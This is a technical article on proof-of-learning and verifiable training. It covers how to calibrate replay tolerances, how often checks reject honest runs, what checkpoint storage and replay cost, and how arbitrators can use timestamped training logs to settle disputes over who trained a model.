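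To set the limits, the customer, or someone acting for it, trains honestly for a few segments, replays each one on several types of GPU, and computes the gradient differences in the same way. It then takes each weight's largest difference across all GPUs and segments. The limits are the percentiles of these maxima, multiplied by a safety factor of 3.

A toy example with four weights and two GPUs shows the procedure. Suppose the differences, in millionths, are 1, 4, 2 and 10 on the first GPU and 3, 2, 2 and 12 on the second. The largest difference for each weight is then 3, 4, 2 and 12. Sorting and tripling these values gives the limits:

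| | 25th percentile | 50th | 75th | 100th | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest honest differences | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 | |
| Limits | 6 | 9 | 12 | 36 | |
| Replay A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 30 | passes |
| Replay B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | fails at the 25th and 50th |

Replay B has a total difference of 20 in the ℓ2 norm and replay A has about 30, so a single distance would rate replay B as the better match. Replay B fails the profile test because all of its weights changed, whereas honest drift leaves some almost unaffected. Taking the maximum for each weight before sorting also ensures that every calibration replay passes its own test.

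Su and colleagues argue for comparing gradients because the distance between weights ignores how much each difference affects the model. The gradient difference is roughly the curvature times the distance, so weights that are 0.001 apart in ℓ2 distance have gradients that differ by 0.1 where the curvature is 100, but by only 0.00001 where it is 0.01.

Comparing gradients makes the test sensitive to changes that affect the loss and tolerant of those that don't. Another argument for it is that clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. That is a weaker reason for this particular test. The committee computes both gradients from the weights at the end of the segment, so a deviation that didn't change those weights wouldn't change the gradients either.

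### How often OVIG rejected honest training

Su and colleagues calibrated the limits on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, with 20 to 192 gigabytes of memory. The ten included gaming, workstation and data-centre GPUs, but not Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUs were not included either. The four models were Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters; BERT-large, which classified news texts; ResNet-152, which classified images; and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text.

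For each model they calibrated on the first 100 training steps and tested the next 3,000 honest steps, without the safety factor:

| Model and trained part | Steps above the absolute limits | Steps above the relative limits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one feed-forward matrix, three input lengths | 0% | 0.03% to 0.40% |
| Qwen3-4B, one attention matrix | 0.13% | 0.23% |
| BERT-large, last layer | 0% | 0.17% |
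| ResNet-152, three convolutions | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, one attention matrix | 0.03% | 0.43% |

A step fails if it exceeds either kind of limit, so the worst combined rate is at most 0.47%. These are good results for limits with no margin, partly because honest differences are usually largest at the start of training, which makes limits set from the first steps generous later on.

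Most of the tests trained only a small part of the model. The feed-forward matrix has 24.9 million parameters, about 0.6% of Qwen3-4B. The honest profiles also stayed below the limits in one test with about a billion trainable parameters. None of the experiments trained a large model from scratch, and drift may well behave differently in that case.

In a second set of tests, Su and colleagues checked whether a customer can reuse limits from another job. They calibrated the limits on 100 segments of one configuration and applied them to 1,000 segments of another, using one-step segments and the safety factor of 3. They trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged.

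| What changed between calibration and use | Highest false-rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Which layers had LoRA matrices | 0.1% |
| Maximum input length | 0.1% |
| The verifier's GPU (three types) | 0% |
| The training dataset | 1.1% |

The average rejection rate over all 31 comparisons was 0.055%, or 17 rejections in 31,000 tests. Eleven of the 17 came from one comparison, in which limits calibrated on mathematics problems were applied to a dataset of general instructions. Limits calibrated on the general instructions produced no rejections on the mathematics problems. Limits from the data with more drift seem to work for the data with less, but not the other way round.

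For planning payments and deposits, Su and colleagues assume that an audit rejects an honest job 0.5% of the time, and call this conservative. But the measured rates are per segment, which makes the assumption less conservative than it looks. In their example of a million-step job, the committee replays 25 segments of 2,000 steps, so each segment may fail only 0.02% of the time if the rate for the job is to stay at 0.5%. At the 0.43% measured without the safety factor, the audit would reject 10% of honest providers, and at the 1.1% measured when the dataset changed, it would reject 24%. The tripled limits may well reach 0.02% in the configuration for which the customer calibrated them, but may not if the customer reuses them elsewhere.

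### What OVIG detected

Su and colleagues then tested four ways a provider could depart from the declared training: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing in lower precision than declared, and slightly altering the input data. They altered 200 of the 1,000 segments in each run, with segment lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps. The committee's test found every altered segment and rejected no honest one. With no misses in 200 altered segments, the true miss rate for a given case is probably below 1.5%.

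The margins are more useful than the perfect score for choosing a safety factor. For one-step segments, the gradient differences typically exceeded the tripled limits by a factor of about 700 in the hardest case and over two million in the easiest. A customer could therefore use a safety factor well above 3 against shortcuts of this kind and have fewer false rejections.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to catch, because a provider who knows the limits can try to stay within them. Su and colleagues tested such a provider, who tried to change 100 chosen predictions in each of three models. They compared OVIG with a tolerance in the style of the 2021 protocol, the largest ℓ2 distance between honest replays. The table gives the share of predictions that the provider managed to change while passing the test:

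| Model and tolerance | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single distance | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| BERT-large, single distance | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-152, single distance | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three, OVIG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chosen predictions were already close calls, so preventing every change is a demanding test. The results are strong evidence against using a single distance limit for long segments, because the limit has to grow with honest drift and eventually leaves enough room for manipulation to matter. They are weaker evidence that OVIG is secure, because the provider used only one method of manipulation and the test did not include the diffusion model.

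### Limits of OVIG

OVIG is designed to detect only deviations that change the gradient by more than the limits, and Su and colleagues exclude tampering with the optimizer state from its scope. Where the loss is nearly flat, weights can move some distance without changing the gradient much. The test also uses only one batch per segment, so a change that matters mainly for other inputs may be hard to detect.

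To save time, the committee can check a random sample of the weights. With 200,000 of the 24.9 million, the sampled percentiles are very probably within half a percentage point of the true ones. But the sample can miss the very largest differences. If a deviation affected only 100 weights, the sample would include at least one of them 55% of the time.

The limits are also only as reliable as the calibration. Su and colleagues assume that whoever calibrates does so honestly, but a customer might want limits tight enough to let it avoid paying, and a provider would prefer loose ones. Su and colleagues therefore make the calibration public so that the committee can check it. This shifts the trust to the committee, and OVIG assumes that most committee members are honest.

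When segments are long, the limits can depend on just a few of the calibration replays. With ten calibration segments of 200 steps each on Qwen3-4B, leaving out one segment lowered some of the relative limits by up to 83%. A calibrator who happened to miss that segment would have set those limits as low as about a sixth of their value, and the safety factor of 3 would not have made up the difference.

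### A calibration procedure

The evidence from these systems supports the following procedure for a new training job.

1. **Fix the measurement.** Choose the segment length, the distance and the number format of the saved checkpoints first, since δ depends on all three. If the prover stores its checkpoints in 16 bits to save space, the calibration should too, because the rounding adds to the error. For random draws, a relative error is a better default than a fixed distance, and for segments of many steps a percentile profile seems better than either.

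2. **Repeat several honest runs.** Train from the declared starting weights with the declared data and settings, and replay segments from each run. Use at least two or three runs with different seeds, because SciCheck's false rejections came and went with the verifier's single reference run. Include the first segments, where drift is often largest, and some after every change in the learning rate.

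3. **Use the hardware that the real check will involve.** Train on the prover's type of GPU and replay on each type that a verifier may use. Replaying on the training machine as well shows how much of the error comes from the change of hardware. If the prover's equipment is still unknown, cover every type that the rules allow.

4. **Replay some segments that should fail.** Leave out a few steps, use the wrong precision or swap a batch, and measure the errors. If they overlap with the honest ones, no margin will help, and the remedy is a shorter segment or a better measure.

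5. **Add a margin and test it on new segments.** OVIG multiplies the largest honest differences by 3 and SciCheck by 10. The factor should be as large as the errors from step 4 comfortably allow. Then replay honest segments that played no part in the calibration. If n of them all pass, the false-rejection rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming the one in 2,900 needed for 29 draws would therefore take around 8,700 replays, which few verifiers can afford. A cheaper safeguard is to replay any failed segment a second time, on the prover's type of GPU, before rejecting the log. The parties should agree on this rule beforehand.

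6. **Let someone other than the prover fix δ.** In outsourced training, the customer or an independent party can calibrate, and the provider should be able to repeat the measurements before it accepts the job. In an ownership dispute, the arbitrator should do it. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could prescribe acceptable ranges, though a range would have to be specific to the model and hardware to mean much.

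7. **Publish δ before anyone can tune it to the result.** For outsourced work, this means before training begins, together with the raw calibration errors. For an old model in an ownership dispute that is no longer possible, so the arbitrator should publish δ before replaying any of the disputed segments. Otherwise it could choose the tolerance after seeing which value produces which verdict.

8. **Recalibrate when the job changes.** A new model, optimizer, number format, segment length or dataset calls for new measurements, and so does a major software update or a GPU type that the calibration did not cover. OVIG's limits survived changes of input length and LoRA layers, but those tests used one language model and plain gradient descent without momentum. If recalibrating for every dataset takes too much computation, the customer can calibrate on the one with the most drift and check the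 others with a few hundred honest segments.

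## What recording and verification cost

Besides affecting the tolerance, the segment length k determines how many checkpoints the prover keeps and how many steps the verifier repeats in each replay. Shorter segments therefore require more storage but less computation per replay.

### Storage against replay

A log of E epochs with S steps each holds about E·S/k checkpoints. Since developers commonly save one per epoch anyway, Jia and colleagues treat those E checkpoints as free and define the storage overhead as

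(E·S/k) / E = S/k

In top-Q selection, the verifier replays Q segments of k steps in every epoch, which makes E·Q·k steps in total. As a share of the training run, that is

(E·Q·k) / (E·S) = Qk/S

Multiplying the two gives

S/k × Qk/S = Q

For a given Q, halving the verifier's work doubles the prover's storage. With one checkpoint per epoch, k equals S, and the verifier repeats the whole run even at Q = 1.

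Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that proof-of-learning can work with little storage or with little verification compute, but they showed these on different logs. They found that checkpoints saved about once per epoch kept the reproduction error well below d_ref, and concluded that the prover needs no extra storage. That is right for drift, but at that spacing top-Q selection does not reduce the verifier's work. In their test with two joined runs, replaying 200 of 78,000 steps was enough to expose the join, but that log had a checkpoint at every step, which takes 390 times the baseline storage.

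### The CIFAR-10 log in megabytes

ResNet-20, the smaller of the two image classifiers, has about 270,000 weights. At four bytes per weight, a checkpoint takes 1.08 MB. The run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, which gives these costs for Q = 1:

| Checkpoint interval k | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 (one per epoch) | 200 | 216 MB | 100% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
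| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2.6% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% |

Momentum adds one number per weight, which doubles the storage. Jia and colleagues halved the storage by saving their weights in 16 bits instead of 32. Neither changes the trade-off, because each multiplies every figure in the storage column by a constant.

For a model this small, all of these logs are inexpensive to store. A prover could save a checkpoint every tenth step and fit them all on a cheap memory stick.

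### What the verifier has to receive

If the dataset is private, the prover also has to send the batches for the replayed steps. For a dataset of size |D|, the expected amount is

|D| · [1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E]

With k = 1 and Q = 1, this comes to about 40% of the data, or 20,000 of the 50,000 images, although the verifier re-runs only 0.26% of the steps. Training uses every image 200 times, so the re-run steps use each image about 0.5 times on average.

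The images are still the smaller part of the transfer. Uncompressed, 20,000 of them take about 62 MB, while the 78,000 checkpoints take 84 GB. The verifier needs all the checkpoints to find the largest update in each epoch.

### Random spot-checks

A verifier who replays n of the log's N segments repeats n/N of the training. Finding a gap covering 10% of the segments with 95% probability takes 29 random draws, regardless of the length of the run. With one checkpoint per epoch, the CIFAR-10 log has 200 segments, so the verifier repeats 14.5% of the training. With ten checkpoints per epoch, it has 2,000 segments and the verifier repeats 1.45%, but the log takes ten times as much storage.

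The trade-off between storage and replay therefore remains, but random selection lowers the product of storage overhead and replayed share to n/E, or 0.145, compared with 1 for top-Q selection at Q = 1. The advantage comes from the run's 200 epochs, since top-Q adds replays with every epoch while the number of random draws stays fixed. In a run of fewer than 29 epochs, replaying the top segment of each epoch takes less computation than 29 random draws, although it doesn't give the same assurance about widespread gaps.

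The verifier also receives far fewer checkpoints, at most 58 for 29 segments, or 63 MB. The amount of training data transferred depends heavily on the segment length. If each segment is a full epoch, a single replay needs the entire dataset. With segments of 39 steps, 29 replays need about 95% of the dataset, and with segments of one step, they need about 7%.

### Regenerating checkpoints instead of storing them

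A prover can commit to more checkpoints than it keeps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, an auditing system for fine-tuning that can store only some checkpoints and recompute the others from earlier ones.

Suppose the CIFAR-10 prover hashes a checkpoint every 39 steps but keeps only one per epoch. When the verifier draws a segment, the prover retrains from the last checkpoint it kept and sends the regenerated files. For 29 draws, the prover repeats about 8% of the run and the verifier repeats 1.45%. Storage stays at 216 MB, and together they repeat less than the 14.5% of the run that a verifier would repeat with full-epoch segments.

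Regenerating checkpoints works with plain hashes only if the prover can repeat its training exactly, because the regenerated checkpoints have to match the commitment. This condition is much easier to meet than the one OPEN-1B meets, because the checkpoints don't have to match across different machines. But the prover has to keep a working copy of the hardware and software it trained with, so the method suits an audit soon after training better than a dispute years later.

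### A language model trained for one epoch

Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, using AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight. They store each weight in two bytes and each average in four, so a checkpoint needs 10 bytes per parameter, or 16.1 GB in total. The weights make up only a fifth of that.

OPEN-1B's training run had 80,957 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps gives about 810 checkpoints, which take up 13 TB, while saving every step would have taken 1,300 TB. Replaying 29 random segments of 100 steps repeats 3.6% of the run. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 H100 GPUs, so one H100 working at the same per-GPU speed would need about 22 minutes per step, 37 hours per segment and 45 days for all 29. Most of that time is due to OPEN-1B's reproducible arithmetic, which made training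 about five times slower.

Per-epoch selection makes little sense for this run because training ended after 0.89 epochs. With Q = 1, the verifier would check only one segment of the whole run, and saving one checkpoint per epoch would leave hardly any checkpoints. The 2021 algorithm as printed never checks the last epoch, so it would accept this log without replaying anything. To spread top-Q checks over the run, a verifier can divide it into blocks of equal length and use those in place of epochs.

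Since no example repeats, the verifier needs only 3.6% of the training data to replay the 29 segments. That is around 14 billion tokens, or 55 GB at four bytes per token. The checkpoints at the ends of those segments total over 900 GB.

**A larger model.** The following estimate is for a model of 70 billion parameters, under these assumptions:

- The model trains on 10 trillion tokens, seen once, in a million steps of 10 million tokens.
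- A checkpoint holds the weights and both of Adam's averages at four bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB.
- Training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, a standard rule of thumb, and each GPU performs 400 trillion of them per second. The whole run then takes 2.9 million GPU-hours.
- The verifier makes 29 random draws and has 16 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

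| Checkpoint interval k | Storage | Share of training replayed | GPU-hours for 29 segments | Time for one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 84 TB | 29% | 846,000 | 76 days |
| 1,000 | 840 TB | 2.9% | 84,600 | 7.6 days |
| 100 | 8.4 PB | 0.29% | 8,460 | 18 hours |

The verifier can replay segments in parallel if it has more GPUs. But even the last row requires it to receive up to 49 TB of checkpoints, which takes about 11 hours over a 10-gigabit connection. With top-Q selection, the verifier would have to read the weights from all 10,000 checkpoints in that row to rank the segments. Those weights total 2.8 petabytes and would take 26 days to transfer over the same connection before any replay could begin.

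### Choosing the interval by price

If a is the cost of keeping one checkpoint and b the cost of replaying one step, a run of T steps with n random draws costs

a·T/k + b·n·k

The first term is storage and the second is replay. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

k = √(aT / (bn))

Suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte per month and a GPU-hour costs $2. Keeping one checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model for a year then costs about $200, and replaying one step costs about $5.80. The best checkpoint interval is roughly 1,100 steps, at which storage and replay cost about $185,000 each. Together they add up to about 6% of the $5.8 million cost of the training run at the same GPU price.

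The prices are only illustrative, but the best interval depends on their square root, so it is fairly insensitive to them. The chance that anyone will check the log matters more. If it is only 1%, as it might be for a log kept in case of an ownership dispute, the expected cost of replay falls a hundredfold and the best interval becomes ten times as long. In practice, the tolerance would probably limit the interval first, because replay drifts further over longer segments.

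### The hardware for one replay

A verifier that replays only a few steps still needs a machine that can train the whole model. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the weights and Adam's averages take up 840 GB, and gradients at two bytes each add 140 GB. That total of 980 GB would nearly fill thirteen 80-GB GPUs. The example assumes 16 because the values that each layer computes for the batch also need memory. The verifier doesn't need the prover's whole cluster, though, because it can work through a large batch piece by piece, as in a replay of OPEN-1B.

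Fine-tuning is much less demanding if the provider trains only LoRA matrices. In tests by Xia and colleagues, this needed about 55 GiB of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model and 64 GiB for a 14-billion-parameter one. One large GPU is enough for either, and the checkpoints contain only the small matrices and their optimizer state.

Jin and colleagues divide the replay into blocks by layer as well as by step, so a block might cover four layers for three steps. The provider records the layer outputs and gradients that enter and leave each block, along with the block's weights and optimizer state at the start and end. A verifier can then replay the block without loading the rest of the model. They designed this for trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. These environments have too little memory for a large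 model.

The extra records can be large. If each layer in the 70-billion-parameter example passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, recording them at one boundary between blocks would produce about 330 GB per step, over a third of the size of a full checkpoint. Fine-tuning uses much smaller batches, so the method suits it far better than pre-training.

### SciCheck's measured costs

SciCheck's verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as simply retraining the model. Nguyen and colleagues measured these times on one H100 for networks of about 300,000 parameters:

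| Network | One retraining | Full verification | Spot-check alone | Spot-check / retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered network | 24.8 s | 51.6 s | 0.38 s | 1.5% |
| Convolutional network | 7.0 s | 12.0 s | 0.88 s | 13% |
| Autoencoder | 6.2 s | 14.6 s | 0.34 s | 5.5% |

Most of the verification time goes into the verifier's reference run, which has as many steps as the scientist's run. Most of the rest goes into fitting the statistical judge. The spot-check took under 1.5 seconds at every network size, and its share of the training time is close to the predicted n/N. Ten segments make up 1.5% of the layered network's run, 12% of the convolutional network's and 5% of the autoencoder's.

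Replay itself therefore doesn't require the high total time. The judge added nothing to the spot-check's accuracy in these experiments, so a verifier could reasonably leave it out. The verifier would still need some honest training to set the tolerance, though probably not a full-length run, and could use one reference run for several submissions. Based on the measured times, checking ten layered networks trained under the same blueprint would take about 55 seconds plus the time the judge takes to score each run, compared with 248 seconds for ten retrainings. But if a scientist posts a new blueprint after a rejection, it requires a new reference run.

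Committing epoch by epoch and deleting the segments that the verifier didn't draw reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. For the layered network in the table, peak storage fell from 2.3 GB to 140 MB. Nguyen and colleagues calculated these storage figures from the size of one real checkpoint. They had not built the ledger, so the reported times and storage exclude it. The models were also so small that the measurements are of little use for estimating how long large checkpoints take to move and load.

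### Extra steps in ReplayAudit

In ReplayAudit, the auditor samples individual steps rather than whole segments. To check a step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and replays training through that step. With a checkpoint every five steps, this means replaying three steps on average. To confirm a reported change in the loss, the auditor must also verify the loss one step earlier, which sometimes requires replaying the previous segment too.

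Xia and colleagues audited a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model, in which they had planted a false report. The auditor found it at the eighth of ten steps drawn for checking. By then it had replayed 34 steps in total and taken 145 seconds, or 40% of the 363 seconds that training took. Replay accounted for most of the time, at about 3.5 seconds per step. Loading a checkpoint took only 0.1 seconds, but the file was already in memory and the auditor had to load only the LoRA state.

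Some of these replays overlapped, so an auditor could save time by sharing them between draws. Still, if each draw is a single step, an audit can take much longer than one would expect from the number of draws.

### OVIG's measured costs

Su and colleagues report that OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation of an unverified training run. The figure is for a modelled run of a million steps on Qwen3-4B, in which a committee of five replays 5% of the segments. They measured the time of each operation on an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, and calculated the total for several segment lengths:

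| Segment length | Segments replayed | Committee time | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 50,000 | 337 hours | 1,547% |
| 100 steps | 500 | 7.7 hours | 28.9% |
| 500 steps | 100 | 5.1 hours | 16.7% |
| 2,000 steps | 25 | 4.6 hours | 14.3% |

The committee replays the same number of steps in every row, so the difference comes from the fixed work for each segment, which includes loading two checkpoints, checking their hashes and comparing the gradients. In the first row, the provider also has to hash a million checkpoints. Very short segments can therefore increase the work of verification as well as the storage needed. The formula Qk/S doesn't include the fixed work for each segment.

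The 14.3% looks too low. If five committee members each replay 5% of the steps, together they do 25% of the training computation, unless replaying a step is much faster than training on it. The paper's dollar estimates also suggest a higher figure. Su and colleagues put the committee's cost for this audit at $6.20. At about $0.70 an hour, the rate implied by their figures for one-step segments, that buys nearly nine hours of GPU time, or 27% of the training run. A customer planning such an audit should probably budget for a quarter of the training cost.

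The customer could save money by replaying fewer segments. At 1% of the segments, the reported overhead is only 3.1%, but that means five draws, which would give a 41% chance of finding a 10% gap. With 25 draws, the chance is 93%.

The 14.3% also leaves out publishing the job and calibrating the tolerance. Su and colleagues suggest calibrating on about five segments. With 2,000-step segments, this means 10,000 steps of honest training, plus 10,000 steps of replay on each type of GPU. For ten types, the total is 110,000 steps, or 11% of the million-step run. A customer can spread this work over several similar jobs, but for a single job it is nearly as large as the reported overhead.

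Lengthening segments from one step to 2,000 steps reduced storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB, a factor of 1,996, because the number of checkpoints fell from 1,000,001 to 501. The data sent to each committee member fell by the same factor, to 4.5 GiB. Few developers would keep a checkpoint at every step, as the one-step baseline does. OVIG's contribution is a tolerance that still stopped the tested manipulations with 2,000-step segments.

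These sizes are for training 24.9 million parameters with plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state. Training all 4 billion parameters with Adam, at 12 bytes per parameter, would make each checkpoint about 480 times larger, and the 501 checkpoints would need 24 TB.

Su and colleagues compared OVIG with the 2024 exact-replay method of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in which the prover logs which way close rounding decisions go. By their accounting, that method adds 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG and needs 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer. The setting favours OVIG because the job trains only 0.6% of the model, but the rounding log covers the whole model's computation.

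The comparison also doesn't apply to exact replay in general. Systems that fix the order of addition, such as OPEN-1B, have no rounding log to store. ReplayAudit, which uses deterministic routines on matching GPUs, lengthened training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the input texts. Almost all of the added time came from the deterministic routines, while hashing the state and saving checkpoints in the background added less than 1%. The provider incurs this overhead on every step, whether or not anyone audits the run, whereas most of OVIG's overhead arises only when the committee replays something.

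With both approaches, the storage needed for checkpoints still grows in proportion to the length of the run. The cryptographic proof by Liang and colleagues is 17 to 20 MiB regardless of how long training lasted, but it covers only the finished model's score.

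## Using a log to settle who trained a model

Suppose company A trains a model in April and publishes the weights on 1 July. In September, company B claims that it trained the model and that A stole it. Both companies have the same file, so the weights can't show which one trained the model. Each submits whatever records it has, and an arbitrator acts as the verifier.

The arbitrator can try to find out who trained the model, but the trainer isn't always the owner. *PoLO* (2025), a design that combines training logs with watermarks, treats ownership as a matter of intellectual property law. A cloud provider that trains a model for a customer may have a perfect training log for a model that belongs to the customer.

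### How the arbitrator proceeds

With two rival claims, the arbitrator can extend the 2021 protocol by comparing dates first and comparing the logs with each other at the end:

1. Compare the disputed file with the last checkpoint of each log. A log that ends at other weights is irrelevant, even if every segment passes.
2. Look up the earliest timestamp for each log, and establish when the other party could first have had the weights. For a published model, this is the release date at the latest. If one side alleges theft, it may be the date of a break-in or of an employee's departure.
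3. Check the signatures, and check that the submitted files match each party's commitment.
4. Test the starting weights, or ask for the log of the model that the run started from.
5. Fix the tolerance and the number of draws, by the same rules for both parties. Then draw segments from each log at random and replay them.
6. If both logs pass, compare their intermediate checkpoints.

Everything before the replays takes very little computation, and may settle the dispute before anyone needs a GPU.

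Separate training runs practically never end at the same weights, as Jia and colleagues found when they replayed whole runs. So if two parties' logs reach the same final weights through different checkpoints, at least one log is false. If all the checkpoints agree, one party probably has a copy of the other's log.

Checkpoints cannot identify who trained a model if the training is exactly reproducible. Anyone with enough GPUs can repeat the OPEN-1B run from its published data and settings and get every checkpoint. Jia and colleagues treat the intermediate weights as the trainer's secret, but in this case others can compute them too, so only dates and outside records can show who trained the model first.

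### Working backwards from the finished weights

If A is the real trainer, B has the finished weights but none of the earlier ones. Jia and colleagues assumed that such a rival also knows the architecture, settings and training data, but not the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. They wanted any method of producing a passing log to take this rival at least as much effort, on average, as training the model.

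Their main argument concerns running the training in reverse. To undo one step, the rival has to find the weights W_(t−1) that satisfy

W_(t−1) − η∇L(W_(t−1)) = W_t

The rival knows only W_t, and the unknown earlier weights appear twice in the update rule, once inside the gradient. Solving for them is easy for a single weight w with the loss w². The gradient is 2w, so with η = 0.1 each step multiplies the weight by 0.8, and a weight of 0.40 must have come from 0.50. Nobody knows a formula that recovers the earlier weights of a deep neural network, so the rival has to guess them, compute the gradient there, see how far the step misses W_t, and improve the guess. Even a perfect first guess takes one gradient computation to confirm, which is about as much work as a training step. Undoing 78,000 steps would therefore take at least as much computation as the original run.

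More than one set of earlier weights may lead to the same W_t. Jia and colleagues prove that, under their noise model, the path backwards is at least as uncertain as the path forwards, so the rival has practically no chance of recovering A's actual checkpoints. The rival's own path, traced backwards, must also end at starting weights that pass the initialization test.

Jia and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, to test whether a rival could save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. They went back 50 steps from a partly trained model and repeated the experiment 35 times. At learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error grew quickly after a few steps. Reversal also took at least about ten times as many gradient computations as training.

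They then reversed 50 steps on their two larger image classifiers. The errors below are shares of d_ref in the ℓ2 norm:

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error, honest single steps | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Largest error, reversed single steps | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Lowest p-value of any layer in the recovered starting weights | about 10^−28 | 0 |

The p-values come from an experiment that trained each model for only 50 steps and then tried to recover its initial weights. The recovered weights failed the initialization test, with p-values far below its limit of 0.01.

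The replay errors are less decisive. Jia and colleagues describe using a tolerance of a hundredth of d_ref in practice. The errors for the reversed ResNet-20 steps are almost five times that limit, but those for the ResNet-50 steps are only 60% above it. With a somewhat looser tolerance, a verifier would have had to rely on the initialization test for ResNet-50.

This is good evidence against one method, over less than a thousandth of a full run. Jia and colleagues conjectured that reversing a training run with numerical root-finding always takes at least as much computation as training the same model, but they knew of no way to prove it. The conjecture is also much narrower than their aim, which covers every possible method. They considered some others, including the joined log that top-Q selection exposed, but showing that several methods fail doesn't rule out one that works.

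Nguyen and colleagues note that later work showed a dishonest party can make a log pass with less computation than training takes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists robustness against such provers as an open problem. Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025) that replay-based schemes still had this weakness.

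### What an early timestamp adds

How much a passing log should sway the arbitrator depends on how often false logs pass. If honest logs pass 95% of the time and false ones 5%, a pass multiplies the odds that the log is honest by 19. If false logs also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The 2021 argument was meant to establish that false logs would rarely pass, but the arbitrator can no longer rely on that.

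The date of a commitment is separate evidence. A commitment to a complete log fixes the final weights, and nobody can commit to particular weights before having them. If A published the hash of its log on 30 April, it had the model two months before the public did. This conclusion requires a sound hash function and a trustworthy date, but it doesn't depend on how hard it is to produce a passing log. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly argues that PoL's known weaknesses do not negate it but give trainers a reason to commit to their checkpoints and data beforehand.

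A log that first appears after the model's release is much weaker evidence, because anyone could have downloaded the finished weights by then. A failed replay may still expose a careless claimant, but the arbitrator learns little about who trained the model if the log passes.

An early timestamp shows only that A had the model by that date. A could have stolen it from a third company in March and committed to it in April. The replays are therefore still worth doing, since they test whether A can give a workable account of the training.

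### Only one party has a log

Suppose A has a log that it timestamped on 30 April, the log passes verification, and B has nothing. Then A has a strong case, because it had the weights before release and has a workable record of how it got them, while B has offered no competing explanation.

A's case is much weaker if its log has no timestamp. B's lack of a log doesn't help A much either, because few developers keep one.

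The dangerous case is the reverse, in which A trained the model but kept no log, and B produces one in September that passes. Chang and colleagues describe such schemes as treating a party with a valid training record for a model as its owner. That rule would award the model to B, so an arbitrator should not apply it to a log that appeared after release.

The arbitrator can ask A for the records that an ordinary training run leaves behind, such as code history, invoices for GPU time, data licences and old recovery checkpoints. Even one checkpoint from the middle of the run may be useful if a storage provider can date it to April. If B's log is from the run that produced the model, the training path it records should pass close to that checkpoint. If it doesn't, B has to explain how A got an intermediate version of the model that is missing from B's log.

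### Both parties have logs, and one predates the release

Suppose A committed to its log on 30 April and B submits a log dated September. If A's log passes verification, A should win, even if B's passes too.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to watermarks. If two parties have valid claims to a model, the judge decides by the timestamps. Someone who adds or extracts a watermark after getting the model can't have the earlier date, provided the owner committed to the model before making it available.

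B could reply that A stole the model from it before 30 April. That claim is coherent, but to support it B needs its own record from before that date, and a log from September is too late.

If A's log fails verification, the arbitrator should first check for recording faults and unsuitable hardware. A's commitment still shows that A had the weights in April, but without a verified account of the training, the arbitrator must rely more on outside records.

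A should therefore commit to the whole log, not just the final weights. A hash of the weights alone would prove possession equally well, but A could fabricate the rest of the log later. Committing to the whole log takes no more space in a public ledger, because a Merkle root and a hash of a single file are both 32 bytes.

If neither log predates the release, Chang and colleagues propose a way to choose between them. The verifier takes a stretch of each log and constructs artificial training data that would move the weights in a similar way. It then trains new models on these data and measures their accuracy on a small set of real test examples. The party whose log leads to the more accurate models counts as the real trainer. The method needs none of the original training data. In their experiments, it distinguished the owner from the attackers they simulated, and it worked better for larger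 models and more complex datasets.

However, the rule picks the best of the logs that the parties submit, so if the real trainer has no log, it will pick somebody else's.

### Someone took the weights before any timestamp

Suppose an employee of A copies the finished weights on 28 April and takes them to B. B publishes a commitment on 29 April, a day before A does. The rule that the earlier timestamp wins would then credit B with a model that A trained.

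The arbitrator should make both parties open their commitments. If B committed only to the finished file, B can show that it had the file by a certain date but has no record of the training, while A has a complete log. This favours A, though less strongly than if producing a log took as much computation as training. If B also committed to a log, replaying the two logs may not show who trained the model. If the employee copied A's log along with the weights, the logs are identical and every replay gives the same result for both.

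At this point the log can't decide the case, so the arbitrator has to look for evidence that someone paid for the computation. There should be plenty for a large model, because a company can hardly use millions of dollars' worth of GPU time without bills, contracts or its own data centre.

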